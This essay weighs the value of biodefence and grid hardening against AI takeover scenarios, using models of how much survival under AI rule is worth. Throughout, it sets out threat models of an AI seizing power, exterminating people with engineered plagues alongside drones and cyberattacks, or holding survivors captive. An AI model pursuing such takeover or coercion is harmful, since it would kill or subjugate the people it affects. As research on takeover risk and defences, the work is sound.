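With illustrative values of 100 for A, 40 for B and 5 for S, a defence with d = 0.8 gains 12 − 4, or 8. With d = 0.95 it loses 1.75. It breaks even at d = 60/65, or about 0.92. But if the AI's machines feel nothing, A is zero and, if no animals survive, extermination leaves an empty world. On a minimalist view, the defence then does harm even when it prevents a takeover, unless human control would also be free of suffering.

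The suffering caused by the killing itself also counts. A plague that gave eight billion people two weeks of agony each would cause about 300 million years of agony in total. An AI that ruled ten million people, with 5 per cent of them in similar agony at any time, would cause 500,000 years of it annually. It would take about 600 years to match the plague's total if its subjects eventually died without pain. A minimalist would therefore prefer subjugation to the plague if it ended within a few centuries, but not if it lasted for ever.

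Knutsson thinks it especially wrong to expose people to a risk of extreme suffering, without their consent, for someone else's *pure benefit*, meaning a benefit that does not reduce anything bad. Getting an injured person to hospital may justify driving fast and slightly raising the risk to pedestrians, but giving a passenger more pleasure does not. Saving someone from an agonising plague is more like the trip to hospital, while ensuring that happy people exist in a million years is, for Knutsson, a purported pure benefit. He concludes that we should generally limit efforts to prevent extinction to those that do not raise the risk of large-scale severe suffering. A mask programme that mostly defeats takeovers could pass this test more easily than a bunker whose occupants would probably end up under AI rule.

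### Domination without misery

People might be comfortable and still suffer a serious wrong. Republican political philosophers define freedom as not living at another's mercy, so a slave whose master happens to be kind is still unfree. An AI that gave its subjects good food, medicine and music could take it all away at any time, and they could do nothing about it.

The economist Bryan Caplan suggested in his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat* that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He observed that past regimes softened when a dictator died and less committed successors took over, and that freer countries abroad also weakened them. An AI ruler need not die and could leave no free country anywhere.

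These are reasons AI rule might last, but lasting longer does not by itself make good lives bad. If each generation's lives are good on balance, a thousand generations contain more good than ten. Permanence makes v negative only if the lives are already bad, or if the loss of all hope makes them bad.

The wrong of domination also does not clearly favour extinction, because an AI that kills people holds the same illegitimate power over them and uses it more completely. Extinction does prevent the domination of people not yet born. But if a comfortable life under AI rule would be worth 0.8 of a free one when the domination itself is set aside, the domination would have to subtract more than 0.8 to make v negative. Someone who thinks it does would have to say that the birth of a child under a permanent human dictatorship is bad even when she grows up healthy, loved and glad to be alive, which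 is difficult to defend.

People have chosen to die rather than live under a tyrant, but a resistance fighter who risks death usually hopes that others will live in freedom afterwards, and extinction leaves nobody to do so. Her choice shows how much she values freedom, and perhaps that v is well below 1, but not that she would want everyone else to die too.

### How a few bad cases decide the sign

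Subjugation could therefore be mildly good in most cases and terrible in a few. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that v is 0.05 and a 10 per cent chance that it is −1. The average is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.045 − 0.1 = −0.055.

A pure mode change would then do harm on average, even though it would do good nine times out of ten. The table varies the chance of the bad case and how bad it is. The last column uses a value of 0.9 for the ordinary case instead of 0.05. All the numbers are illustrative.

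| Chance of the bad case | 0.05 or −0.2 | 0.05 or −1 | 0.05 or −10 | 0.9 or −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.048 | 0.040 | −0.051 | 0.881 |
| 5% | 0.038 | −0.003 | −0.453 | 0.805 |
| 10% | 0.025 | −0.055 | −0.955 | 0.710 |
| 20% | 0 | −0.160 | −1.960 | 0.520 |

If the ordinary case is worth g and the bad case −b, the average is negative when the chance of the bad case exceeds g/(g + b). That threshold is about 4.8 per cent when g is 0.05 and b is 1, 0.5 per cent when g is 0.05 and b is 10, and 47 per cent when g is 0.9 and b is 1. Someone who thinks ordinary life under AI rule is nearly as good as freedom can therefore ignore a small risk of the bad case unless that case is extremely bad, but the risk matters to anyone who thinks such a life is worth little more than extinction.

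The same effect occurs in health economics. In one of Schneider's examples, a treatment adds ten years to each patient's life. Bob's health has a value of 0.2 and Claire's 0.4, so they gain an average of three quality-adjusted years. At £38,000 per patient, the treatment costs about £12,700 per quality-adjusted year, which is within a limit of £20,000. Adding Alice, whose health has a value of −0.1, lowers the average gain and raises the cost to about £22,800 per quality-adjusted year. This exceeds the limit, so none of the three gets the treatment.

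Nobody has good evidence on whether the chance of a terrible subjugation is 1 per cent or 20. The many possible routes to disaster are a reason to raise the estimate. But the estimate should cover only cases where a defence saves people from extermination, which excludes AIs that always wanted to keep people alive for cruel purposes. People saved this way seem more likely to face confinement and forced labour than torture on a cosmic scale.

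A defence can also have positive value when the average value of disempowerment, v, is slightly negative. At v = −0.055, a defence breaks even if about 95 per cent of the extinction risk it removes becomes disempowerment. If the share is 80 per cent (d = 0.8), the defence is worth 0.156 per unit of extinction risk removed, compared with 0.24 at v = 0.05. If there is no later-death risk, a recovery chance of just over 5 per cent would bring the average value of disempowerment back to zero. The sign of v is decisive mainly for defences against an AI that already rules, because nearly all of the extinction risk they remove becomes disempowerment.

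### Who may decide that others are better off dead?

People have a poor record of judging whether others' lives are worth living. Patients with locked-in syndrome are fully conscious but can move little except their eyes. According to *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury*, 35.8 per cent of healthy people in one study would want doctors to withdraw treatment if they were in this condition, and another 38.9 per cent were unsure. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* describes a survey of 65 locked-in patients in which 72 per cent said they were happy and 7 per cent wanted euthanasia. Yet 58 per cent would not want to be resuscitated if their heart stopped, so some patients who were happy still did not want their lives prolonged.

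Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues (2019), in *An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life*, interviewed 19 locked-in patients in Poland, mostly by tracking their eye movements. Under Polish law they could not stop invasive ventilation once it had begun, and twelve had first received it in an emergency. All 19 said they would choose their current life support again, although two had a clinically significant wish to die sooner. Their carers, mostly partners and close relatives, overestimated how depressed they were. The sample probably favours patients who were coping well, because the researchers had contacted 103 families and every patient they interviewed had a carer at home, support that survivors of a takeover might lack.

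Schneider concludes that society should never count extra years of someone's life as a loss. Alice may have good reasons to go on living, such as her faith or her family, and she can refuse the treatment if she doesn't want it. In biodefence, this would mean treating a negative v as zero whenever survivors would be free to end their own lives, however badly others might rate those lives. In the example with a 10 per cent chance of v = −1, the average would rise from −0.055 to 0.045.

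This reasoning fails if the AI does not let people die. Hostages are valuable only while they are alive, and an AI that wanted people for its own purposes would probably guard them closely. If survivors had no way out in 30% of the bad cases, the average would be 0.045 − 0.03, or 0.015. If they had no way out in half of the bad cases, it would be −0.005. People may also stay alive out of fear, or because others depend on them, so their survival doesn't prove that they are glad to be alive. Leaving the judgement to survivors is therefore reasonable for poverty or confinement, but much less reasonable for captivity designed to be inescapable.

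People can also give or refuse consent beforehand. Akova (2026), in *Not all extinctions are equal*, imagines a small group that painlessly kills everyone without anyone else's consent. In another scenario, the last people on a ruined Earth expect a grim future and choose a painless death together. Akova thinks trying to prevent the second extinction might even be wrong. A government that refused to buy masks because it thought its citizens would be better off dead would not be killing them, but it would be deciding for them without asking. If it bought the masks, anyone who would rather die than live under an AI could choose not to wear one.

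Children born after the takeover could not make that choice. Survivors could decide not to have children, if the AI allowed it. If it did not, people who had no say in buying the masks would bear the risk of a terrible life. Knutsson finds this kind of imposed risk the hardest to justify.

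## What are biodefence and infrastructure hardening worth on each view?

Masks, air filters and backup power also protect people from terrorists, laboratory accidents, natural epidemics and storms. Survivors of those disasters would still govern themselves, so the diversion ratio d is close to 0 and the relative value of subjugation, v, has little effect on the benefit. The decision to buy such equipment therefore depends more on v when more of the danger comes from AI.

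### What biodefence costs and how well it works

*The Four Pillars* compares five kinds of breathing protection. The protection factor is the number by which the equipment divides the particles a wearer inhales, so a factor of 100 means it stops 99 per cent of them.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price | Cost per day over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05–0.10 | $0.05–0.10 |
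| Disposable N95 mask | 10–100 | $0.50–1 | $0.25–0.50 |
| Reusable respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 | $0.10–0.50 |
| Powered respirator with a fan | About 10,000 | $600–2,500 | $5–15 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–10,000 | $50–100 |

Reusable respirators protect better than disposable masks for about the same daily cost, while anything better costs at least ten times as much. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin says he paid about $50 for his. Snyder-Beattie is fairly confident that cheaper silicone and a simpler design could cut the price to $10. His $50 million figure for Norway assumes the $10 price. At $50 each, 5.5 million respirators would cost $275 million.

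He also gives them a shelf life of 20 years, whereas *The Four Pillars* says more than 10 and notes that the usual recommendation is about five. A respirator therefore costs between 50 cents a year ($10 over 20 years) and $10 a year ($50 over five years).

The plan aims to store 30 million respirators in the United States by the end of 2027 for less than $500 million. The federal government bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024. It also had about 540 million disposable N95 masks in 2022. At one mask each per day, the country's 50 million essential workers would use those up in about 10 days, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators*. Snyder-Beattie's cautious estimate of the cost of a respirator for everyone on Earth is $100 billion.

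Most countries would probably run short. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) recommends that they prepare to use idle equipment from private companies, change shift patterns and house vital workers at their workplaces.

A protection factor measured in a laboratory overstates how much a mask slows an epidemic. If two people both wear respirators that filter air in both directions with a protection factor of 100, the dose passing between them falls by a factor of 10,000, but the chance of infection falls by less. In data from a British COVID-19 contact-tracing app, the chance of infection rose roughly with the square root of the length of contact. From this, *Estimating the population-level effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions* (2024) predicts that N95-type masks would cut the number of people each patient infects by a factor of nine.

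That would have stopped COVID-19 but not measles, because each measles patient infects 12 to 18 people in an unprotected population. If the square-root rule held for much larger reductions, a 10,000-fold fall in dose would cut infections a hundredfold, which would easily stop measles. This extrapolates a long way from one disease and assumes people wear the respirators properly.

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), the RAND study of the three kinds of attack, concludes that physical defences could plausibly work against all three. But Patel and colleagues deliberately assume that officials act quickly and the public mostly complies. In practice, some people would lose their masks or refuse to wear them. Snyder-Beattie names human error as one of his plan's main weaknesses, and says he has not yet worn a respirator for a full working week.

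Cleaning the air in buildings requires people to do less. *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* argues for filters and germicidal light partly on the ground that they could stop an outbreak before anyone noticed it. But they cost far more. *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks*, a 2023 draft that 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities have since replaced, put the cost of upgrading every commercial building in the United States at about $214 billion. The researchers estimated that mass deployment would cut the spread of a disease like measles by 68 per cent, and that this would be roughly a third of the effort needed to prevent a pandemic.

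The evidence from real buildings is weaker. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes*, a randomised trial, found that staff in homes with filters lost about 20 per cent fewer working days to illness. The uncertainty ran from 45 per cent fewer to 16 per cent more, so the difference could easily be chance. Over five years, fifteen filters would cost a home £10,275, or about £154 million across all care homes in England. Filters also remove smoke and dust, and the modelling studies in *Health Benefits of Air Purification* often find that this benefit alone exceeds the cost, though not in every setting.

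Far-ultraviolet light, which kills germs but barely penetrates skin, might eventually do the job better. *Advancing Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (Justen, 2025), an MIT thesis, includes a review of the light's safety by international experts, which concludes with research that should be done before wide use. For an emergency in the next few years, Snyder-Beattie suggests glycol vapour, the mist used in theatrical fog machines. It can cut airborne germs by a factor of 10,000 in a closed room, but he expects a factor of only about 30 in a real building, where the air keeps moving. *The Four Pillars* puts the cost of testing such improvised methods at $5 million to $10 million a year.

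Early detection would cost less than $100 million a year under the same plan. The aim is to detect any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1 per cent of people. If infections double every three days, that gives about a month's warning before most people have caught it. When Snyder-Beattie gave the interview, the leading American project expected that, by the end of the year, it would be able to detect a pathogen only once 1 per cent of people had been infected.

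### How much of the risk comes from AI?

Snyder-Beattie puts the chance of a biological catastrophe that would threaten human survival within our lifetimes at 1 to 3 per cent. It is unclear whether this includes attacks by AI systems. Earlier in the interview he listed an AI gambling on biological weapons among the ways a plague could kill everyone, which suggests that it does. But he then compared the estimate with a separate, hypothetical 30 per cent for extinction from AI, and a biological attack by an AI would count towards both figures. When Wiblin pointed out that the two risks are connected, Snyder-Beattie agreed but did not say how he had divided them.

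The estimate can also change quickly. Snyder-Beattie used to put the chance of extinction from mirror bacteria alone at 1 to 2 per cent. After most of the scientists who had wanted to build them agreed not to, he thinks it may be down to 0.25 per cent. An agreement among a small group of researchers may therefore have removed about as much risk as a large stockpile could, at very little cost. Most of his team's budget still goes to prevention.

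For example, if the extinction risk from human attackers and accidents alone is 2 per cent and biodefence halves it, the probability of extinction falls by 0.01. Halving the risk is the least that Snyder-Beattie's team hopes its plan will achieve. With d at 0, this reduction is worth 0.01 on the scale where a good future is worth 1.

For AI, suppose that the chance of takeover is 10 per cent and that the takeover itself kills everyone in 5 per cent of cases, as Greenblatt guesses. If half of those exterminations use biological weapons and biodefence stops half of them, it removes

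0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00125.

With d = 0.8, each unit removed is worth 0.2 + 0.8v, where v is the average value of disempowerment after allowing for later deaths and recovery. At v = 1, the AI part is worth 0.00125, which adds 12.5 per cent to the ordinary benefit. At v = 0.01, it is worth 0.00026 and adds 2.6 per cent. At v = −2, it is worth −0.00175, which reduces the ordinary benefit by 17.5 per cent.

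The ordinary benefit also depends slightly on v, because people whom masks save from terrorists in 2030 may still lose control to an AI in 2035. If the catastrophe would come before any takeover, averting extinction leads to a good future in 90 per cent of cases and to disempowerment in 9.5 per cent, so it is worth 0.9 + 0.095v instead of 1. The next table includes this correction and gives values as percentages of the value of a good future.

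| v | Ordinary benefit | AI part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.986 | 0.115 | 1.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.026 | 0.927 |
| −1 | 0.805 | −0.075 | 0.730 |
| −2 | 0.710 | −0.175 | 0.535 |

The programme is worth having in every row, and its price is unlikely to change that. At the official American value of about $10 million per life, a gain of 0.535 per cent is worth about $53,500 per person, while fifty years of respirators at the cautious price would cost $500 per person.

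### What would reverse the total

With the other inputs unchanged, the programme would do harm only if v were below about −4.7. For people now alive, that would mean captivity so cruel that one year of it cancelled out nearly five good years.

The total turns negative more easily when takeover is more likely, because biodefence then leaves more people alive under AI rule, and more of those it saves from terrorists later lose their freedom. At v = −2 the total turns negative if the chance of takeover is above about 22 per cent, and at v = −1 if the chance is above 37 per cent. At v = −2 it also turns negative if more than 21 per cent of takeovers begin with extermination, instead of the assumed 5 per cent. Someone who shares Levin's view that nearly everyone would die could well believe the share is that high.

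The ordinary risk could also be smaller than 2 per cent. At v = −2, biodefence does harm if the risk is below about 0.5 per cent, and at v = −1 if it is below about 0.2 per cent. The risk could be that low if Snyder-Beattie's estimate consists mostly of AI attacks, or if the period it covers is cut short. For example, if AI systems will either rule the world or have made it safe from plagues by 2031, only the first five years of ordinary risk count. A risk of 2 per cent spread evenly over 50 years is 0.2 per cent over five.

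For someone at v = 0.01, the total would realistically reverse only if the programme raised the probability of a takeover from 10 to about 10.9 per cent. It might do this by, for example, drawing many of the best people away from work on controlling AI.

Biodefence may work less well against an AI than the example assumes. An AI might combine a plague with drones and attacks on computer networks, which Snyder-Beattie calls another weakness of his plan. If biodefence stopped a tenth of biological exterminations by AI instead of half, the AI part and the harm at v = −2 would both shrink to a fifth of their size, while the ordinary benefit of masks would stay the same.

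The example also leaves out pandemics that would kill many people without threatening the species. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate by the Center for Global Development, a Washington research institute, of an even chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Including such pandemics makes a reversal still less likely for anyone who cares about people now alive.

Human attackers might switch to other weapons. A commenter on *Focus on broad (and passive) defense technologies for biosecurity* suggests that the likeliest substitute is chemical weapons, which the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used after its biological programme. Chemical weapons can kill thousands of people but do not copy themselves and spread, so a switch to them would bring back very little of the extinction risk.

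### Is biological risk lowest where takeover risk is highest?

The worked example treats the two risks as independent. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) gives a reason to think they move in opposite directions. AI speeds up biology as a whole, and a better understanding of biology brings people closer to being able to build a plague that kills everyone, even if every AI system refuses to help them. The danger lasts until some AI is powerful enough to stop anyone from using that knowledge. Biological risk is therefore lowest if AI goes quickly from being useful in the laboratory to ruling the world. But a quick transition leaves little time to make sure the AI is aligned, so the risk of takeover is high.

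Suppose slow and fast progress are equally likely. With slow progress, the ordinary biological risk is 3.5 per cent and the risk of takeover is 2 per cent. With fast progress, these risks are 0.5 and 18 per cent. The averages are still 2 and 10 per cent, and everything else stays as before.

| Progress | Value at v = 0.01 | Value at v = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| Fast | 0.25 | −0.20 |
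| Average | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The average is higher than in the first example because biodefence now saves people mainly in the world where they are likely to stay free. But someone who is sure progress will be fast gets much less from biodefence at v = 0.01 and should oppose it at v = −2. The true figure for fast progress is probably worse than −0.20, since a very strong AI also has a higher d.

The claim applies only to plagues that people make. The risk that an AI uses biological weapons to take over is probably highest where the risk of takeover is highest. Some causes also raise both the risk of a plague made by people and the risk of AI takeover. A company that releases a poorly tested model may both help a terrorist and lose control of its own system, and a government that can't regulate laboratories may fail to regulate AI companies too.

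Commenters on the essay question its first step too. One objects that the essay assumes AI will speed up biology but not the management of biological danger. Another suggests steering AI towards monitoring and early warning, which would lower biological risk without a takeover. A third disputes the premise that nobody can build such a plague today, and guesses that a state could have done so decades ago for perhaps $100 million. If so, part of the ordinary risk already exists and does not depend on how fast AI advances. The negative correlation is plausible for terrorists who need new science, but it seems too weak to justify ignoring biodefence if AI advances fast.

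### Infrastructure hardening

Hardening differs from biodefence because most of the blackouts and breakdowns it would prevent could not kill everyone. Its ordinary benefit is mainly the lives and income it saves in storms, wars and sabotage.

The cheapest measures are plans and equipment for essential workers. *Long-term Cost-effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) considers spending about $40 million on planning how to feed and supply people after a global loss of electricity. This would pay for preparation and research but not for rebuilding the grid, which would cost vastly more.

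An expensive programme could feed the United States for centuries even if every crop died and none could ever grow again, according to Snyder-Beattie's team. The country already has about 18 months of food in storage and in the supply chain, much of it meant for animals. Bacteria that live on natural gas could then feed everyone for 500 years, using about 15 per cent of the country's gas production and 6 per cent of its electricity. The factories would cost about $500 billion. They would also need a working grid, so they would be worth little unless the grid was protected too.

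Suppose a country's grid has a 10 per cent chance, over a lifetime, of failing for months, and that such a failure would kill 1 per cent of the population and cost each survivor $50,000 in income. Suppose also that hardening the grid halves that chance. At $10 million per life, the lives saved are worth $5,000 per person and the income saved about $2,500, for a total of about $7,500. In the United States this comes to about $2.5 trillion, so a hardening programme could cost up to that much and still pay for itself without counting AI.

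For the AI part, suppose that a tenth of the exterminations during takeovers depend on failed power and water, and that hardening prevents half of that tenth. Hardening then lowers the probability of extinction by 0.00025, which is worth $2,500 per person if everyone saved stays free. But hardening can also lower the total risk of takeover by taking away an AI's threats, or raise it by preserving an economy worth seizing. The table adds the AI part to the ordinary $7,500 for three such changes in risk. Amounts are in dollars per person, and v is the value that people now alive put on their remaining years under AI rule.

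| Risk of takeover | d | v = 0.9 | v = 0.01 | v = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls from 10 to 9.9% | −3 | 10,750 | 17,425 | 32,500 |
| Stays at 10% | 1 | 9,750 | 7,525 | 2,500 |
| Rises from 10 to 10.1% | 5 | 8,750 | −2,375 | −27,500 |

A change of a tenth of a percentage point in the risk of takeover can outweigh all the protection that hardening gives against storms and saboteurs. The ratios of −3 and 5 are extreme because hardening directly removes so little extinction risk but has much more effect on who can seize power. The design of the programme therefore matters more than its size. Paying for a switch that lets engineers cut off a data centre could easily be worth more than spending a much larger sum on stronger pylons.

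### Compared with preventing takeover

Lowering the probability of takeover by one percentage point shifts that probability from the average takeover to a good future. In the biodefence example, 95 per cent of takeovers leave people alive at first, so the shift is worth 1 − 0.95v per unit of probability. Dividing the total value of biodefence by that amount gives the reduction in takeover risk that would do as much good.

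| v | Fall in takeover risk worth as much as the whole biodefence programme |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.6 percentage points |
| 0.01 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 0.37 |
| −2 | 0.18 |

If AI rule is nearly as good as freedom, biodefence is very hard to beat, because halving the ordinary risk of extinction does as much good as removing three quarters of the risk of takeover. If subjugation is worth almost nothing, as it is when survivors get one galaxy in 4 billion, cutting takeover risk from 10 to about 9.1 per cent does as much good as halving the ordinary risk of extinction. If the value of subjugation is v = −2, cutting takeover risk from 10 to 9.8 per cent is enough.

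The comparison also depends on how much each dollar reduces risk. *The Four Pillars* puts the cost of its first three parts at under $1 billion. Suppose this achieved the full halving of ordinary risk, and another $1 billion spent on controlling AI systems lowered the risk of takeover by half a percentage point. Biodefence would then be the better buy at v = 0.9 and v = 0.01, and AI control at v = −1 and v = −2. Both assumptions are guesses. The biodefence money would mainly protect Americans, and estimates of what AI safety research achieves per dollar are even less reliable than estimates for masks.

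Denkenberger and colleagues made this kind of comparison for hardening, and give a probability of 50 to 88 per cent that the $40 million for planning would do more good per dollar than research on the safety of artificial general intelligence. In an earlier draft, they report that AI safety came out ahead for the first dollars only when they set four variables in one model, and seven in the other, to pessimistic values at the same time. They still judged AI safety more important overall and thought it should receive more money in total.

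These positions are compatible because the first few million dollars in a neglected field usually do much more than the next few million in a crowded one. But one of the models relies partly on a poll of people at an Effective Altruism conference, and both models date from before AI agents began breaking into companies. The comparison also covers whether industry could recover, but not who would control it afterwards. For someone with a low v, it therefore supports cheap planning against solar storms and nuclear war much more than it supports hardening against AI.

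### When people disagree about v

A government has to decide about masks even if its citizens put v anywhere from 0.9 to −2. It could average their views. With equal weight on 0.9, 0.01 and −2, the average v is about −0.36 and the biodefence programme is worth 0.85 per cent of a good future, so the stockpile is easily worth having. The AI part of that value is slightly negative, so a shelter meant only to keep a few thousand people alive after an AI takeover would not be worth building.

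A drawback of averaging is that the answer depends on how one compares value across moral views, and the total view can dominate the others. This hardly matters for the stockpile programme, which is still worth about 0.93 per cent when v is close to 0, but the shelter's value depends entirely on it.

A more cautious government might choose whichever option has the better worst case. If −2 is the lowest v it takes seriously, it should still buy the masks, because they do more good than harm even at that value. If it also takes −10 seriously, the total falls to −1.025 per cent, and under this rule it should not buy them. But at v = −10, a 10 per cent chance of takeover already makes humanity's whole expected future slightly worse than extinction, so a government that followed the rule would have to welcome a plague released by terrorists. It is hard to see why the most pessimistic view of captivity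 should decide the policy.

A milder version compares the most the government could regret each choice, meaning how much it could lose compared with the better choice. If it does not buy the masks and v turns out to be 0.9, it loses 1.101 per cent of a good future. If it buys them and v turns out to be −10, it loses 1.025 per cent. The second loss is slightly smaller, so the government should buy the masks. If the lowest possible v is −2, the most it can lose by buying them is their price.

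People can often avoid the disagreement by choosing defences with a low d. At d = 0, each unit of extinction risk removed is worth 1, whatever v is. At a negative d, the defence is worth most to the people who most fear AI rule. For example, one programme might remove 0.002 of extinction probability with d = 0.95, while another that costs the same removes only 0.0005 with d = 0.

| Programme | v = 0.9 | v = 0.01 | v = −2 |
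|---|---|---|---|
| Removes 0.002, d = 0.95 | 0.00181 | 0.00012 | −0.00370 |
| Removes 0.0005, d = 0 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 | 0.00050 |

The second programme removes a quarter as much extinction risk, but it is better for everyone except the person at v = 0.9, who would still prefer it to doing nothing.

A low d favours protecting large numbers of people who could resist a takeover. Snyder-Beattie points out that this may take more masks than an ordinary plague would. Besides power workers and nurses, people would have to go out to defend computer networks and shut down data centres, and he would like society to be able to fight a war against an AI even if it uses biological weapons. That is a reason to buy well over 30 million masks, the plan's target for America.

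It also favours buying early. Snyder-Beattie worries that a hostile AI could design new pathogens faster than a smarter, friendly AI could get factories to make masks and filters, because a genetic sequence is just information. Masks that people already have at home could help them defeat an early attack, when d is lowest, but if the masks arrive after the AI has won, they would mostly affect how many people it rules.

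If some citizens still object, the government can combine biodefence with work on controlling AI. In the worked example, the AI part of biodefence's value is a loss of 0.00175 for someone at v = −2. Lowering the risk of takeover by 0.06 percentage points would offset that loss and leave them with the full ordinary benefit of biodefence. People at v = 0.9 gain very little from the extra work and lose only their share of its cost.
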